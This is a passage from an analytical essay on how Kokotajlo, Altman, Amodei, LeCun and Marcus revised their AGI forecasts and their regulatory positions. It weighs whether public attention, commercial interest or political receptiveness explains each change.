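Kokotajlo has changed his predicted date for AGI more often than anyone else here, and he has usually said why. The New York Times introduced him to a wide public in June 2024, and reported that in a job before OpenAI he had guessed that AGI might arrive in 2050. He made his first big revision in 2020, while he was still unknown, moving the date decades earlier after OpenAI released its language model GPT-3. He told Douthat that this was when he thought AGI would probably arrive in his lifetime, "maybe in this decade or so", and that it had been a blow to him.

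By the time of the Times article, he put the chance of AGI by 2027 at 50% and the chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70%. AI 2027, the scenario, appeared in April 2025. A month later he said "more like 2028". In November 2025 he wrote on X that progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario and that he now said "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". The scenario tracks several milestones, so these forecasts don't all concern quite the same event, but his dates clearly moved later.

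Opponents took the slipping date as a sign that the whole story was false. David Sacks had written in August 2025 that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", because no company had suddenly accelerated ahead of the others. It does look bad that the forecaster's date was three years away in June 2024 and still about three years away in May 2025.

But a sensible forecast can keep moving back in this way. Someone who thinks the event has a 20% chance of happening each year, given that it hasn't happened yet, will always give a median date a little over three years away (0.8³ is about 0.51). Each year without the event moves that date back by a year, although the forecaster has learned nothing new and made no mistake. His forecast moved from 2028 to about 2030 in only six months, which is more than this effect can explain, and he attributed the change to slower progress.

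There is little sign of audience capture here. His new followers had come for an alarming scenario, and over the next year he told them twice that it would take longer. He moved his forecast past the year in the scenario's title, and may even have moved it too far. If Greenblatt's estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic is right, the original timing of that step was more accurate than the revised one.

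### Altman

In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman ran Y Combinator, which invests in young companies. He wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In a second post a few days later, he called on governments to regulate its development. He was then well known in Silicon Valley but little known outside it, and he had no AI product to sell or protect.

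On 16 May 2023, six months after ChatGPT had made him famous, Altman told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. Senator Richard Blumenthal read the 2015 sentence aloud and suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind. Altman talked about jobs in reply. He said that if the technology went wrong, "it can go quite wrong", only after Marcus, testifying beside him, pointed out that he had not said what his worst fear was. Two weeks later Altman signed the one-sentence statement on extinction. Another signatory, the Google DeepMind executive Lila Ibrahim, told Fortune (2026) that the risk is "not zero" and that anything beyond that is guessing.

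On 8 May 2025 he testified to the Senate again, before Ted Cruz's Commerce Committee, and said that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing powerful AI would be "disastrous" for America's lead. This comes close to reversing his earlier licensing proposal, since a licence that an agency can withhold is a kind of prior approval. His critics conclude that he never meant the first proposal. They can point out that within days of the 2023 hearing he said OpenAI might have to leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the EU's AI Act, though he soon added that it had no plans to leave.

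At the TED conference in April 2025, he attributed his change of position to having seen more of how government works. He said he no longer thought a licensing agency was quite the right policy, though he still saw a need for some external testing. He gave this explanation at the time, but cited no event or result that a reader could examine. He had also not said that the danger had shrunk. In September 2026 he changed direction again and responded favourably to Amodei's call for a slower pace, as Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*

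### Amodei

Amodei has evidence that he worried about AI risks before he became prominent. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he dates his work on them to 2016. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the paper he has in mind, appeared that June, when he was an unknown researcher at Google. It deals with accidents, such as a cleaning robot breaking things to finish faster, not extinction.

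His estimate has hardly moved since he became well known. In a 2023 interview he put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation at 10–25%, and in 2025 he told Axios 25%, the top of that range. In the November 2026 essay he rejects the idea that building AI is like "rolling a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster, because developers and governments can change the odds. This doesn't contradict the 25%, which may be a guess about what they will actually do, but it suggests that he no longer wants to be known for a number.

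His requests of governments have changed considerably, and not always in the same direction. In July 2023 he told a Senate subcommittee that within two to three years AI could greatly widen the range of people able to carry out a biological attack. He compared future models to cars and aeroplanes, and wanted each new model to pass a "rigorous battery of safety tests" before release. In 2025 his company backed laws that required only disclosure. In January 2026 he still called transparency legislation the right place to start (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026).

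That month's essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), also warned against "doomerism". Amodei objected to who had gained attention in 2023 and 2024, when he thought "some of the least sensible voices rose to the top", often through sensational social media accounts. In his view, they had called for extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. Quartz read the essay partly as a "positioning statement" by the head of a frontier lab. The blogger saanyaojha, in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, knew of the complaint that Amodei stokes fear to protect his market but didn't believe it.

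By June 2026 he wanted the government to be able to block a model. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* he explained that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so early laws might have imposed useless paperwork and missed the real danger. He had expected disclosure to produce the evidence for better laws. Then his own company's model, Claude Mythos Preview, was so good at finding security holes that he considered the matter settled. He proposed compulsory outside testing, patterned on the Federal Aviation Administration, for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and AI that automates AI research.

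His explanation is specific and he gave it at the time, but it is a little too neat. He presents the aviation model as a step beyond transparency, and says little about having asked the Senate for much the same thing three years earlier, using the same comparison to aeroplanes. He had expected the biological danger by about then, but it was still one that "may soon follow".

In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities". He wrote that he had become convinced of this over the last few months, and that AI had been advancing drastically fast since about the summer. He published the essay four days after Coxon's thread, and told CNN the next day that he mostly agreed with Coxon. paddo thinks Amodei accepted Coxon's account of the problem but none of Coxon's solution. Coxon had written that the last stage of the race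 "should not be launched from a private company's Slack", while Amodei wants Anthropic to set its own pace and invite evaluators to watch.

The uproar may have affected the timing or sharpened a sentence, but it can't have given him the idea. The June essay had already said that stricter measures might be needed "relatively soon", and Anthropic co-founders had signed the July letter on "deliberately pacing" AI.

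### Attention or business?

Sacks accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Karpf makes the milder and, I think, better point that even if Amodei is sincere, he called for a slower race while he was winning it. Anthropic was preparing its share sale and telling investors about a market worth $30 trillion. If commercial position explains what company heads ask for, we would expect those in the lead to favour rules and slowdowns that hold others back, and challengers to resist them.

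| Date | Speaker | Asked for | Company's position | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Altman | licences for the most capable AI | clear leader | receptive |
| July 2023 | Amodei | safety tests before release | small challenger | receptive |
| May 2025 | Altman | no prior approval | leader, with rivals closing in | hostile to regulation |
| 2025 | Amodei | transparency only | growing challenger | hostile to regulation |
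| June–September 2026 | Amodei | power to block models; a slower pace | ahead, by Karpf's account | increasingly receptive |
| September 2026 | Altman | open to a slower pace | overtaken, by Karpf's account | increasingly receptive |

The simple commercial theory fits Altman in 2023 and Amodei in 2026 well. It fits Amodei in 2023 poorly, because he ran a small company and asked for a requirement that would be expensive to meet. It fits Altman in 2026 only with an added assumption, since a firm that has fallen behind should want to move faster, though he might instead want the leader to wait for him. With a little ingenuity, one can make the theory fit almost any of these cases, which is a reason to trust it less.

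The last column offers a better explanation. Both men asked for more when politicians were willing to listen and for less when they weren't. Amodei more or less says so when he writes that the modest measures safety advocates had pursued "have felt like all that was possible". Public attention may therefore have affected them chiefly by changing what politicians would consider. Flattery can hardly explain the change in Altman's position, because he was about as famous in May 2025 as in May 2023 and said nearly the opposite.

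Amodei's shift is easier to defend than Altman's. In the hostile year of 2025, Amodei asked for less but still publicly opposed the ten-year ban on state AI laws, and positions like that angered Sacks. Asking for less than you want when you can't get more is ordinary politics. Altman told a friendly committee chairman that a proposal much like his own earlier one would be a disaster. He would need a better reason than having seen how government works, or people will keep attributing his change to commercial motives. Kennedy reports that Hinton, who has no shares in either company, is pleased that Anthropic warns about its own technology.

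### LeCun

LeCun held his current position before most of the public knew him. In 2019 he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in Scientific American that AI would have no urge to dominate, because that urge comes from evolution and AI did not evolve. In October 2020 he wrote of GPT-3 that building intelligent machines by scaling up language models was like building high-altitude aeroplanes to go to the moon. The aeroplanes would break altitude records, but reaching the moon would require a completely different approach.

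Then the models improved and Yann LeCun's audience grew. In January 2022 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that a system trained only on text, even "GPT-5000", would never learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table, because no text contains that information. Within about a year chatbots were answering such questions correctly. He usually replies that a model can produce the right sentence from similar sentences without understanding how objects behave. That may be so, but he had predicted that the models would get the answer wrong, and his claim that they lack understanding is harder to test.

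LeCun's dates have slipped too. In March 2023 he predicted that in five years nobody in their right mind would use language models of the current type. At Davos in January 2025 he gave the current approach another three to five years, which moved the deadline from 2028 to between 2028 and 2030. Neither deadline has passed. But in June 2026 Amodei wrote that AI models produced most of the code at the major AI companies, and these were still language models, so the field would have to change quickly for LeCun's prediction to come true.

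Critics used to attribute LeCun's confidence to his employer, Meta. His views on existential risk did suit the company, but his views on language models were inconvenient for it. Meta was spending billions on its own language models while LeCun, its chief AI scientist, called the technology an off-ramp from the road to human-level AI. He left in late 2025 to found AMI Labs, which works on systems that learn how the physical world behaves. His commercial interest now matches his opinion, but he held that opinion five years before he founded the company.

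His language went from "preposterously ridiculous" in 2023 to "complete B.S." in 2024. Axios reports that he called every p(doom) a wild guess and doom itself "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", which sounds milder, but it gives no date for the remark. He has kept his position while colleagues such as Bengio have changed theirs. We would expect this if having committed to a view in public made him less likely to change it. We would also expect it if he believes his theory and hasn't yet met evidence that he thinks refutes it.

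### Marcus

Marcus used the moon comparison first, in The New Yorker in November 2012, just after deep learning's first great success. He wrote that Hinton had built a better ladder, "but a better ladder doesn't necessarily get you to the moon". He thought neural networks would need help from systems that handle symbols and explicit rules, as older AI did. LeCun wants to move beyond language models but still learn everything with neural networks. The two therefore agree about what won't work but about little else, and Marcus has complained that LeCun adopted, without giving credit, criticisms he used to dismiss.

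In March 2022 Marcus published an essay called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. Within a month OpenAI released the image generator DALL-E 2, and that April Altman wrote on Twitter that he wished for "the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic". OpenAI released ChatGPT later that year, and people still quote the essay's title back at Marcus.

Gary Marcus says critics of his essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" should read past the title. He wrote in the essay that deep learning is at its best where "rough-ready results" will do, and that it remains unreliable where errors matter. He didn't say progress would stop. In December 2022 he correctly predicted that GPT-4 would impress everyone and still make foolish errors and invent facts. His defence is fair to the text, but he chose the word "wall", which implies that progress would stop.

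His second defence is cleverer. When models got much better at mathematics and logic, partly by writing and running computer code, he argued in 2025 that this vindicated him, because code is symbolic and the companies had quietly built the hybrid he had been recommending. The argument has some merit, but few people who read him in 2022 can have understood that a language model with a code interpreter would count as a win for his side. If his claim is that "deep learning alone" is not enough, and every improvement counts as an addition to deep learning, it is difficult to say what he would accept as a defeat.

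To his credit, he has sometimes made predictions that others can hold him to. At the end of 2024 he publicly bet Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, that AI would not manage eight of ten hard tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include writing large programs without bugs and turning published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

Marcus testified to the Senate in May 2023 and has had a much larger readership since. I can't find a claim about the limits of language models that he has made more strongly since then than in his 2022 essay. His readers may well reward him for finding the next embarrassing error. One could test this by comparing how often he posts such errors as his following grows with how often the models make them. He has disappointed both camps on risk. He signed the pause letter and told the senators that AI needs a dedicated agency,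 but in September 2026 he called extinction by 2030 absurd.
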